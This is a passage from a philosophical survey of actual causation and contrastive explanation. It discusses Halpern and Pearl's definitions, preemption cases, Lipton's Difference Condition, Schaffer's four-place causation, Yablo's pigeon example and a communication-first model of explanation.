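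Halpern defends letting the verdict depend on the model's variables. If the model contains a variable for how the fire started, the modeller presumably cares how it started, and the verdict should reflect that. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) argues that many supposed counterexamples describe two different stories in the same words, and that adding variables makes clear which story is meant. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl) calls the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model represents the situation better, as often happens in court. Whether this makes causes depend on the observer is a separate question.

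Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, consider backup cases the most severe problem with Pearl's definition. They also complain that variables like "Billy's stone hits" seem to build the answer into the model. Their own definition uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing sequences of actions, and starts from the list of actions actually taken. The cause of a result is the shortest opening stretch of that list that meets two requirements. The result must hold from the end of the stretch onwards, and it must not come about if we delete the stretch and carry out whichever of the remaining actions are still possible.

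This works for the run with 12 without freezing anything. The list contains no test at 3, so nothing prints "composite" once we delete the test at 2 and the print command that followed it. But the definition does worse if the backup also acted. In one of Liu and Belle's examples, a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the effect is that it is holding at least one of them. If we delete the first action, the robot still picks up D, so the definition counts both actions together as the cause, even though the robot was already holding C after the first. By the same reasoning, Suzy's and Billy's throws would jointly be the cause of the broken window. Liu and Belle deliberately gave up handling preemption to keep the definition simple, and they do not claim that it is better overall.

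### Do people's judgements fit together?

All of these definitions aim to match what people say about particular cases, and there are signs that no definition can. Suppose that an engineer flips a railway switch, so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives as it would have done anyway. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. But the equations can be identical to those for the run with 12:

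| Railway | Run with 12 |
|---|---|
| Engineer flips the switch | Test at 2 succeeds |
| Train takes the right-hand track | Program issues the print command |
| Train does not take the left-hand track | Test at 3 does not succeed |
| Train arrives | Program prints "composite" |

If we freeze "the train takes the left-hand track" at "no" and suppose that the engineer left the switch alone, the train takes neither track and never arrives. Under the modified version of the definition, flipping the switch therefore caused the arrival. Halpern answers by discounting situations that are much less normal than the actual one, such as one in which the train takes neither track. Rosenberg and Glymour object that this would also discount the situation in which an accurate Billy throws and misses, which showed Suzy's throw to be a cause. Halpern does not find that situation so abnormal.

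Philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes the two cases. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have published seven definitions of actual causation, and Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, shows that they first looked for a difference in the structure of the equations and later relied on which events depart from the default. Beckers argues that their later definitions fail by their own standards on either view. If the structure matters, the definitions give the wrong result for variants of the railway case, and if departures from the default matter, they give the wrong result for preemption cases in which the backup does not depart from the default.

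Clarke, in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, argues that no coherent theory could match people's judgements about both kinds of case. Jo eats a mint that contains a stimulant and its antidote, and falls asleep at midnight, as she would have without it. In an informal survey, people denied that the mint caused her to fall asleep. Anna takes an amber pill that puts her to sleep, and a black pill that would have done so if the amber one had not blocked it. Here people said the amber pill caused her to fall asleep. Clarke then describes a single evening that fits both stories. The woman is the same, the mint is the amber pill, and the antidote is the chemical that sends her to sleep. Each story leaves out some of the facts, so anyone who accepts both judgements must take one back on learning the rest. The modified version avoids this by counting the mint as a cause too, against the popular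 judgement.

Hitchcock concludes that neither Pearl's definitions nor any later ones perfectly capture people's judgements about which event was the cause. He had already suspected, in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), that these judgements do not follow any single coherent concept. But he does not think this damages Pearl's wider theory. We can use the equations for Suzy and Billy to work out what would happen under any intervention without deciding whose throw was the cause. For Hitchcock, actual causation is a specialised notion built on the causal structure that these equations describe. It may be partly subjective, as justice may be, even though the structure is objective.

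In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell starts from a simple answer to late preemption that Lewis rejected. Without Suzy's throw, the window would have broken slightly later. That would have been a different event, so the actual breaking depended on her throw. Lewis objected that a dog barking in the distance also makes the glass vibrate and so changes the breaking very slightly, which would make the bark a cause. McDonnell thinks the bark does count as a cause by Lewis's own standard, because Lewis had set out to find *all* the causes of an event, however uninteresting.

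McDonnell concludes that philosophers have confused contributing to an outcome, which means affecting it in any way at all, with making a difference to it, which means settling whether it happens rather than some particular alternative. In a firing squad of eight, every bullet contributes to the prisoner's death, but no single bullet makes the difference between death and survival, although the squad as a whole does. This distinction explains why people feel pulled both ways about overdetermination. He does not say which idea should be called "causation".

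The distinction helps less with Suzy and Billy. Neither throw made the difference between a broken window and an intact one. If a distant bark contributes by shaking the air, so does Billy's approaching stone. Neither difference-making nor contribution implies that Suzy broke the window and Billy did not, so we still need something like Halpern and Pearl's freezing.

Contributions are easier to separate in the run with 12, because the test at 3 never ran and so contributed nothing. The test at 2 did contribute, and whether it made a difference depends on which alternative we compare it with. It made the difference between printing "composite" after one test and printing it after two, but not between printing "composite" and printing "prime".

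## What changes when we ask why this happened rather than that?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen points out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" is several questions in one. Hunger doesn't explain why he ate the apple rather than a pear, since a pear would have fed him as well. A better answer is that Eve offered him an apple. But hunger is a good answer if the question is why he ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve untouched. If the question is why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it, hunger helps only if Satan was not hungry. Eve's offer answers this question too, but because she made it to Adam, not because the fruit was an apple.

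The best answer changed each time the foil did, though the meal and its history stayed the same. Van Fraassen traces the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hannson circulated in 1974.

### The parts of a why-question

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so he starts by defining such questions. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gives them three parts:

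- The **topic** is the statement that the questioner wants explained, such as "Adam ate the apple".
- The **contrast class** is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as "Adam ate the apple" and "Adam ate the pear".
- The **relevance relation** settles what sort of reason the questioner wants.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class. It is true only if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A is a reason of the requested kind.

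The relevance relation can change the answer even when the topic and the alternatives stay the same. We can explain why blood circulates by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that they are expecting company. If they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants to hear that the switch is closed and current is flowing through it. Van Fraassen puts no limit on what the relation can be, so critics object that any answer could count as relevant.

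Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Suppose a mother asks why her son has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only some of them. If she is comparing him with his brothers, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose she has just heard that every member of his country club had untreated syphilis too, and she asks why he got paresis rather than any of the other members. Van Fraassen thinks that this question has no answer.

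### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton proposed a more definite rule for what an answer must contain, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. Smith's syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, got paresis, provided Jones did not also have syphilis. Eve's offer of an apple explains why Adam ate an apple rather than a pear, provided nobody offered him a pear.

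If a race takes place at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie, the altitude can explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Dennis Temple's view doesn't allow for this difference. He held that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", so we can explain P and then add that P ruled Q out. But then whatever explains why Johnson won rather than Christie would also explain why he won rather than Williams.

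Lewis's rule for explaining why P happened rather than Q was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. He visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have brought him to Oxford. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would still satisfy this rule if Oxford had invited him too, but it would then not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The Difference Condition also implies that it would not, because the Oxford invitation would be the corresponding event.

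Lipton admits that his rule is incomplete. He does not define "corresponding", and the rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer, so there is no second case to compare it with. He suggests adding a counterfactual about how earlier events would have differed if the foil had happened.

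Such counterfactuals are usually vague, because there are many ways an event might not have happened. Lipton thinks this is why people ask contrastive questions. A foil narrows the alternative and holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. A complete list of the conditions that produced the smoke would include many that the engine needs to run at all, and a driver who removed one of those would only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* leads to the fault.

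### Schaffer's four places

On Lipton's view, the foil helps us choose among existing causes, whereas Schaffer makes it part of causation itself. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) quotes Schaffer's formula, "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives to the cause and the effect. When each set has only one member, c* and e*, his test is whether e* would have happened if c* had. When people say simply that c caused e, the listener has to supply the alternatives from the conversation.

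Schaffer argues that treating causation as contrastive solves five paradoxes, including one about absences and one about transitivity. The paradox of absences is that failures, such as a gardener's failure to water the plants, seem to cause things although nothing happened. If the gardener was napping, Schaffer takes the cause to be the nap, an ordinary event, with watering as its alternative. The gardener's napping rather than watering the plants caused them to die rather than live.

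However, the Queen didn't water the plants either, and they would have lived if she had. By Schaffer's test, her attending to royal duties rather than watering the plants also caused them to die rather than live. He can reply that nobody would call her a cause, because people talking about the garden never have her watering in mind as an alternative. This explains why the claim sounds absurd, but the claim is still true by his test when stated in full. In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle find Schaffer's treatment of absences unsatisfactory. They prefer to start from contrastive explanation and leave scientists to discover the processes that produce an effect.

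Transitivity is the principle that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. It seems to fail in a story by Michael McDermott. A terrorist is about to set off a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off, so he presses the button with his left forefinger instead. The bite caused him to press with his left finger, and pressing with his left finger caused the explosion, but the bite does not seem to have caused the explosion. Schaffer fills in the alternatives:

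| Cause | Effect | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites rather than barks | Man presses with left finger rather than right | yes |
| Man presses with left finger rather than walking away | Bomb explodes rather than staying intact | yes |
| Dog bites rather than barks | Bomb explodes rather than staying intact | no |

In one row, the alternative to pressing with the left finger is pressing with the right finger, and in the next it is walking away, so the two claims cannot be chained together. Schaffer holds that causation is transitive as long as the alternative to the middle event stays the same.

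A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is harder for Schaffer. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder's rolling rather than staying put caused the hiker to duck rather than stand upright, and ducking rather than standing upright caused the hiker to survive rather than die. Standing upright appears to be the same alternative in both claims, yet the boulder's rolling did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have survived if it had stayed put. Schaffer could say that standing upright in the path of a boulder and standing upright on a quiet hillside are different alternatives. But then "rather than standing upright" does not fully state the alternative, and we need to know what else was happening.

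A structural model already contains that information:

```
hiker ducks    = boulder rolls
hiker survives = hiker ducks or boulder does not roll
```

Forcing the boulder to stay put changes whether the hiker ducks, and forcing the hiker not to duck while the boulder still rolls changes whether the hiker survives. But forcing the boulder to stay put does not change whether the hiker survives. All three results follow from the two equations, and an interventionist can accept that causation is not always transitive. Hitchcock (2001) used equations of this kind to study transitivity, and his account strongly resembles Halpern and Pearl's.

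### The case for two places

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, argue that "c causes e" has the same truth conditions in every conversation. They accept that causes make a difference and that a difference requires an alternative, but they think the circumstances of the case fix the alternatives, whatever the speakers have in mind. On their account, c causes e if both happened and some relevant alternative to c would have led to something significantly different from e. The absence of c always counts as a relevant alternative. So Susan's theft of a bicycle caused her arrest because she would have stayed free if she had stolen nothing, even though stealing a canoe would also have led to her arrest.

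Montminy and Russo also accuse some of their opponents of changing the facts of a case while claiming to change only the conversation. In an example of Hitchcock's, Captain shouts "Fire!" to Assistant, and their intended victim hears the shout, ducks and survives. People are unsure whether the shout caused the victim to survive. *Causation and contrast classes* (Northcott 2008), which also defends the four-place view, tries to settle the question by adding detail. If a crowd was already carrying the victim out of range, the shout made no difference. If the assassins were waiting on a balcony with plenty of time and had agreed on a silent signal, the shout saved the victim. Montminy and Russo agree with both verdicts, but the two stories describe different events, so a two-place theory can also give different answers. Evidence for Schaffer's view would have to come from a single story about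 which the same sentence is true in one conversation and false in another.

They make the same complaint about Schaffer's variation on the dog story, in which the dog should have bitten off the terrorist's head. In that version, its biting off only a finger does seem to cause the explosion. But there the dog could have killed the man, a possibility that was remote in the original.

This is a good reply to those examples, but Montminy and Russo still have to explain why the gardener's watering is a relevant alternative and the Queen's is not. They appeal to norms, including moral norms, social norms and what usually happens. These norms reflect general human interests, not the speaker's, so the theory's answers depend on people but do not change from one conversation to the next.

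The two theories also have more in common than the argument suggests. Anyone who knows which four-place claims are true and which alternatives are relevant can work out the two-place claims, because c causes e whenever at least one relevant pair of alternatives makes the four-place claim true. But someone who knows only that c causes e cannot work out which pairs do so.

### Tests in law, genetics and physics

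Weber and De Bal ask whether lawyers and scientists gain anything by stating the alternatives. Schaffer had argued that lawyers do. Suppose a lifeguard naps and a boy drowns. The nap caused the drowning if the alternative is paying attention, but not if it is going off to smoke. Only the first comparison matters in court, because only paying attention would have been lawful. The effect needs an alternative too. If an unlicensed practitioner operates on a patient who dies, the court needs to know whether the patient would otherwise have died the same day or lived another forty years.

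Weber and De Bal use guinea pigs whose colour depends on two copies of a gene. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb caused a BB animal to be black, but having BB rather than Bb did not, because it would have been black either way. With snapdragons, the effect must also be contrasted with an alternative, because RR flowers are red, Rr flowers pink and rr flowers white. Having Rr rather than RR caused a flower to be pink rather than red, but not pink rather than white.

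One example from physics is an aluminium rod, which lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. Heating it from 50°C to 250°C rather than leaving it at 50°C caused it to lengthen. Heating it to 250°C rather than to 100°C did not, because it would have lengthened at 100°C too.

Weber and De Bal conclude that causation is a four-place relation in law, genetics and physics, and that many two-place claims are ambiguous and have no fixed truth value. Stating the alternatives helps lawyers discard irrelevant claims and shows geneticists which claims they still need to investigate. But physicists do not need to state the alternatives, because their shared background knowledge prevents confusion.

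It is clearer that stating the contrast is useful than that the two-place claim is ambiguous. Montminy and Russo could say that having BB caused the guinea pig to be black, because a relevant alternative, bb, would have made it white. The two-place claim would then be true but uninformative.

The rod shows why physicists can do without foils. By the formula Weber and De Bal give, a one-metre rod lengthens by about 4.4 millimetres when heated from 50°C to 250°C, and by about 1.1 millimetres when heated from 50°C to 100°C. So heating it to 250°C rather than 100°C did cause it to lengthen by 4.4 millimetres rather than 1.1. Anyone with the formula can work out every such comparison, and the same is true of the rules for guinea pigs and snapdragons.

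### Foils in Pearl's framework

These rules are equations of the kind that make up a structural causal model, and Pearl's test for whether X causes Y already compares two settings of X, x and x′. To state one of Schaffer's claims in such a model, we let x and y be the actual values and x′ and y′ the alternatives. The claim is true by Schaffer's test if do(X = x′) would give Y = y′. So an interventionist can express a foil without adding anything to the theory.

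Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, does this formally. He starts from Halpern's modified definition of actual cause and adds Lipton's Difference Condition. His example is a program that classifies pictures of small animals by five features and answers "unknown" if the combination is not in its table:

| Feature | Bee | Fly | Beetle | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
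| Stinger | yes | no | no | no |
| Eyes | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Compound eyes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wings | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the program classifies a picture as a bee. All five features are actual causes of this output, because changing any one of them would change the answer to "unknown". Now someone asks why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly". Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings of the same variables, one actual and one imagined. The actual setting must be at least part of an actual cause of "bee". The foil, "fly", must be false, and the imagined setting must be at least part of an actual cause of "fly" in some situation that is possible in the model. Every variable must have a different value in the two settings, and the pair must include as many variables as these conditions allow.

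The stinger and the four wings explain why the answer was "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly has no stinger and only two wings. The six legs and five compound eyes are irrelevant because a fly has them too. If the foil is "beetle", the number of eyes also matters, and if it is "spider", all five features do. Someone who knew only that the animal had four wings could still give a good answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?", although they could not list everything that made the program answer "bee".

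This example also shows that a foil can require more changes than the but-for test does. Removing the stinger alone would change the answer from "bee" to "unknown". To get "fly", we have to change the wings as well.

Miller also defines contrastive causes for questions that compare two actual cases, such as why a program gave one answer today and another yesterday. For both kinds of question, Miller uses the foil to select from the causes that Halpern's definition identifies, and notes that another definition of actual cause could replace Halpern's.

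The two accounts agree that a foil can rule out some causes, but they disagree about what to say when several remain. When the prime-testing program received 91, it printed "composite" rather than "prime". The power supply was a but-for cause of "composite", but cutting the power would have made the program print nothing, so the foil rules out the power supply. Three other changes would have produced "prime": replacing 91 with 97, forcing the test at 7 to fail, or editing the print command so that it printed "prime" when a test succeeded. For an interventionist, the input, the successful test and the wording of the command are therefore all causes of "composite" rather than "prime", and none is more of a cause than the others.

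There can be several differences between what happened and the foil, the alternative named in the question, and the foil alone does not pick out one of them as the cause. Lipton left open what to do in that case. On the insight-based account, the cause is the difference that best explains the output. Van Fraassen came closer to this account than Lipton did, since he held that the factors an explanation singles out are what people ordinarily call the causes. He also sketched ways to grade answers, with "rather less confidence" than he had in the rest of his theory. But he conceded that in a deterministic process, where each state leads to exactly one next state, answers that cite different earlier states may all be equally good.

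## What makes one explanation more insightful than another?

If the cause of an outcome is whatever best explains it, we need to know what makes one explanation better than another. Philosophers have proposed several standards, and an example from Stephen Yablo makes them easy to compare. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at red targets and ignore targets of any other colour. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. We could say it pecked because the target was scarlet, or because the target was red. Both seem true, but most people think "red" is the better answer.

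Naming a foil does not determine whether "scarlet" or "red" is the more insightful explanation of why the pigeon pecked rather than ignoring the target. The pigeon would have ignored a blue target, which is neither scarlet nor red. The interventionist test doesn't determine this either, because swapping the scarlet target for a blue one is an intervention on both properties.

### Four standards

In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher proposed unification as the standard, on which a good explanation shows that a few patterns of reasoning cover many different facts. "The target was red" fits a pattern that covers the pigeon's pecks at scarlet, crimson and cherry targets, while "the target was scarlet" covers only the scarlet ones. But "the trainer had rewarded it for pecking at targets like this" fits a broader pattern that also covers pigeons that learned to peck at blue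 targets, so unification seems to favour citing the bird's training over citing the colour of the target.

Strevens thinks an explanation should include only what made a difference to the event. In *Depth* (2008), he starts with a detailed description of the causal process that led to the event, and removes details for as long as the rest still guarantees the event. We can remove the exact shade of the target, because any red would have made the pigeon peck. We can't replace "red" with "coloured", because the pigeon would have ignored a blue target. Strevens also requires that all the cases the description covers work through similar causal processes. Otherwise we could make the description even more abstract by writing "the target was red or someone tickled the pigeon".

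Yablo's own standard is proportionality, which requires a cause to contain enough detail for its effect and no more. He uses two counterfactuals to show that "red" meets this standard as the cause of the pigeon's pecking. If the target had been coloured but not red, the pigeon would not have pecked, so "coloured" is too general. If it had been red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so "scarlet" is too specific.

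Stability is the extent to which a causal link would survive changes in the circumstances. The link between the target's colour and the pecking fails in the dark or if the pigeon wears a blindfold, whether we call the colour scarlet or red, so stability does not help us choose between the two descriptions. It does count against less direct explanations. Suppose the trainer keeps red targets in the left-hand drawer and blue ones in the right-hand drawer. Taking a target from the left-hand drawer made the pigeon peck, but this link would fail if somebody rearranged the drawers.

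Proportionality therefore looks like the best standard for this case. Woodward adapted it to interventionism by requiring that changes in the cause match changes in the effect. In his 2010 version, a good causal claim accurately describes the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and includes nothing else.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this requirement cannot show that "red" is better than "scarlet". A variable needs at least two values, and "the target was scarlet" gives only one. If the other value is "not scarlet", the claim is misleading, because the pigeon would also peck at a crimson target, which is not scarlet. But interventionists place no other restriction on variables, so the other value can be "cyan". Changing the target from scarlet to cyan always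 stops the pecking, and changing it back always restores it. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore meets Woodward's requirement just as well as "red rather than another colour" does.

One might reply that the scarlet-or-cyan variable leaves out most colours, and that a good variable should cover every possibility. Franklin-Hall answers that this goes too far in the other direction. Suppose that the pigeon also pecks if someone gives it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. We now have three candidates:

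| Description of the cause | Actual value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | scarlet target | cyan target |
| Middle | red target | target of another colour |
| Broad | red target, food, tickling or stimulation | none of these |

If covering more possibilities made an explanation better, the broad variable would give the best explanation. Ecologists would then have to explain a fall in the number of rabbits not by a rise in the number of foxes, but by a single factor that is present if there are more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapses the warrens. Scientists don't explain things this way, and such an explanation gives very little idea of what happened to the rabbits.

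Requiring stability does not avoid this result. The broad claim is at first less stable than the claim about red targets, because it depends on the conditions that every item on its list needs: the red target needs light, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. But Franklin-Hall points out that we can write these conditions into the variable, so that its actual value becomes "red target in good light, or food in moving air, or ...". No change of circumstances can then break the link, so this monstrous variable does best on all three counts.

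Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on which variables are acceptable. They could require variables to represent natural properties of the world, but she worries that this would amount to copying whatever categories scientists already use. Or they could appeal to human interests. John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can already manipulate. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall proposes that the best explanations provide the most stability for the least detail.

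### Woodward's reply

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts the counterexample of scarlet and cyan and replaces his requirement. Under the new one, the better of several true causal claims about the same effect is, other things being equal, the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on. "Red rather than another colour" is better than "scarlet rather than cyan" because only from the first can we infer that the pigeon would peck at crimson and ignore blue.

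Woodward also no longer requires a one-to-one match between causes and effects. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had described a case in which Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be absurd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 just because X being 22 would have had the same effect.

He responds that the broad variable combines several variables. An experimenter can decide whether to show the pigeon a red target and, separately, whether to tickle it, so these are different variables, each with its own route to the pecking. A model that separates them predicts that a blindfolded pigeon will stop responding to red targets but still respond to tickling. A model with one combined variable cannot represent this difference, so it is worse by the new requirement.

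This deals with the broad variable but weakens the case for "red". A variable for the target's exact shade, together with a rule for which shades make the pigeon peck, shows what the pecking depends on as fully as "red" does. Woodward admits that his requirement permits us to use the simpler variable but doesn't oblige us to. The simpler variable is justified because, once we know whether the target was red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. The shade might still make a difference to something else, such as how hard the pigeon pecks, so we have to specify the effect before we can say which details are irrelevant.

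Woodward also compares only explanations that someone can actually write down. Even if the behaviour of the stock market follows in principle from fundamental physics, nobody has derived it, so there is no physics explanation to compare with an economist's.

Blanchard (2020) is more optimistic that interventionism can explain the preference for "red". In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard argues that interventionism does explain why people prefer moderately abstract explanations, because these strike the right balance between specific and general.

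I think Franklin-Hall is right about the interventionist test itself. Woodward needs an extra rule about which variables count as separate, and a preference for fuller information, and neither follows from the statement that a cause is something whose alteration would alter the effect. He does not regard proportionality as a condition for being a cause. "The target's being scarlet caused the pigeon to peck" remains true for him, although it is less informative than it could be. (He also considers a stricter test, on which *every* way of making the target not scarlet would have to stop the pecking. The claim would then be false, but he thinks this test rules out too many ordinary causal claims.)

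### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl built a definition of explanation on top of their definition of actual cause. It is relative to a person, whose knowledge they represent as the set of contexts that the person considers possible. For that person, an event or combination of events explains a fact if it meets four conditions:

1. The fact holds in every context that the person considers possible.
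2. In each of those contexts where the event happened, it was a sufficient cause of the fact. A sufficient cause meets all the conditions for an actual cause, except that it may include irrelevant additions.
3. No smaller part of the combination meets the second condition.
4. The person considers it possible that the event happened and also possible that it did not.

The fourth condition rules out explaining something to people with facts they already know. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working with asbestos for years. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear what asbestos does. Halpern and Pearl therefore extend the definition so that an explanation can include part of a causal model.

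What a listener already knows can reverse Yablo's verdict on the pigeon. Suppose a woman in the next room knows about the training, hears the pigeon peck, and knows that only a red target could have set it off. She can work out that the target was red, so "it was red" explains nothing to her. "It was scarlet" does explain the pecking, because for all she knew the target was crimson.

Halpern and Pearl also grade explanations. In one example, Victoria has a tan, and someone suggests that she got it on holiday in the Canary Islands. This isn't a full explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny, given her tan and her trip, is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

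Halpern and Pearl measure an event's explanatory power as the probability that it would cause the outcome if it happened, judged before anyone learns of the outcome. A dropped match has high power to explain a forest fire, and the presence of oxygen has very little. A falling barometer has no power to explain rain, because it never causes rain. But more powerful explanations tend to be more detailed and therefore less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to trade power off against probability, and they do not say which explanation is best overall.

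### Explanation as help for a listener

Strevens thinks the study of how people talk about explanations is worth doing only to get a clearer view of explanation itself, as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion to see the stars more clearly. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard argue that much of what philosophers have said about explanation itself is really about how people communicate explanations. They think that Halpern and Pearl put too much into their definition. If Bob has seen the scarlet target and asks why the pigeon pecked, the fourth condition excludes "because it was red", since he already knows that it was. Yet this is the natural answer, and he learns something about the pigeon from it.

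Harding and colleagues keep the requirement that an explanation cite an actual cause, and derive the rest from a model of conversation. Bob, the listener, has asked why something happened. He assigns probabilities to several possible causal situations, each consisting of a structural causal model and a context. He also faces a decision problem, a set of actions with a reward for each action in each situation. Alice, the speaker, knows which situation is real and wants to help him. The answer "because X = x" is true in exactly the situations where X = x is an actual cause.

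The calculation has four steps. In them, w is a situation, m is an answer, a is an action, R(a, w) is the reward, and "∝" means "is proportional to".

```
1. literal listener    P0(w | m) ∝ prior(w) if m is true in w, otherwise 0
2. usefulness          U(m, w)   = sum over a of p0(a | m) × R(a, w)
3. speaker             S(m | w)  ∝ exp(β × (U(m, w) − cost(m)))
4. pragmatic listener  P(w | m)  ∝ prior(w) × S(m | w)
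```

In the first step, an imaginary listener takes the answer literally and rules out every situation in which it is false. The second step calculates the average reward this listener would get, where p0(a | m) is the probability of choosing action a after hearing m. In the third, Alice compares the usefulness of the possible answers, after subtracting a penalty for answers that are long or hard to follow. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best one. The listeners' choices of action depend on a similar number. Finally, Bob considers which situations would have led Alice to choose the answer she gave.

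The goodness of an answer is the reward that Bob can expect after hearing it, minus the reward that he could have expected without it:

```
goodness(m, w) = sum over a of p(a | m) × R(a, w)
               − sum over a of p(a) × R(a, w)
```

Suppose Bob wants to show off the pigeon and is deciding which targets to buy. He knows that it pecks at scarlet, but not whether it also pecks at crimson or blue. He gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4. He gets a reward of 1 for buying exactly the colours that work, and 0 otherwise. Alice can say that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, red, "scarlet or blue", or coloured. Giving an answer takes no effort, and everyone always picks the best option, choosing at random if there is a tie. The table shows how useful each answer is to a literal listener.

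| The pigeon pecks at | "scarlet" | "red" | "scarlet or blue" | "coloured" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet only | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scarlet and crimson | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| scarlet and blue | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| all three | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

"Scarlet" is true in all four situations, so a literal listener learns nothing from it and has one chance in four of buying the right targets. "Red" is true in two of them, which raises the chance to one in two if the pigeon pecks at crimson.

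Alice picks the highest number in the row for the real situation, so she gives a different answer in each situation. The pigeon actually pecks at scarlet and crimson, so she says "red". Bob reasons that she would have said "coloured" if it pecked at blue as well, so he buys scarlet and crimson and gets a reward of 1. Without an answer he would have had to guess, with an expected reward of 1/4, so the goodness of "red" is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. If she had said "scarlet", he would have concluded that only scarlet works, bought the wrong targets and got a reward of 0. The goodness of "scarlet" is −1/4, so this answer is worse than no answer, even though it is true.

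The result depends on Bob's plans. If he planned to use only scarlet targets, no answer would affect his reward, and "red" and "scarlet" would both have a goodness of 0.

### Which virtues follow from the model

The pigeon example shows how the model produces a preference for proportionality without a rule requiring it. Harding and colleagues derive four other virtues in a similar way.

Good explanations suit the listener's interests. A neighbour's thatched house has burned down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, doesn't know whether the thatch, the drought or some combination of them was to blame. Replacing his roof has a reward of 0. Keeping it has a reward of 1 if only drought matters, and −1 otherwise. Either explanation would rule out one of his four possible models, but the thatch is more relevant to his decision. He expects −1 from keeping the roof after hearing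 about the thatch, and −1/3 after hearing about the drought. This example is less convincing than the pigeon, because if Bob always chose the better option, he would replace the roof whatever Alice said. The thatch is the better answer only if he sometimes makes mistakes. With β = 1, for instance, he would replace the roof 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch and 58% of the time after hearing about the drought.

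Good explanations also suit what the listener already knows. Usually this means citing a cause the listener doesn't know about, but not always. Suppose Charlie is cross with Bob, who arrived late today and forgot Charlie's birthday last week. Bob knows that his lateness is at least part of the reason. If Alice tells him "Because you were late", that still helps him, because she would have mentioned the birthday if it mattered. He can then apologise for the lateness alone.

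To derive a preference for stable relationships, Harding and colleagues consider a speaker who does not know what the listener is planning. They assume the listener must choose one variable to change, and that his score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose a tenth of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters whenever there is a drought, which gives a score of 0.6, while changing the weather matters only for thatched houses, which gives 0.1. The speaker should therefore cite the roof. If either is enough for a fire, the scores are 0.4 for the roof and 0.9 for the weather, so the speaker should cite the drought. Experiments have found the same reversal in the causes people name.

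The preference for simple explanations comes from the effort an answer takes. If two flatmates both drank Bob's milk, naming both is more useful than naming one, and Alice will name both unless the longer answer is too much trouble. Halpern and Pearl's third condition would rule out naming both as the cause, because each flatmate's drinking was already a cause by itself.

Unification is missing from this list. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the work, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard expect the model to produce this virtue, among others, but they do not derive it. They also accept that scientists often ask why something happens without facing a particular decision, and that the model needs more work before it covers such cases.

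### Does insight already depend on causation?

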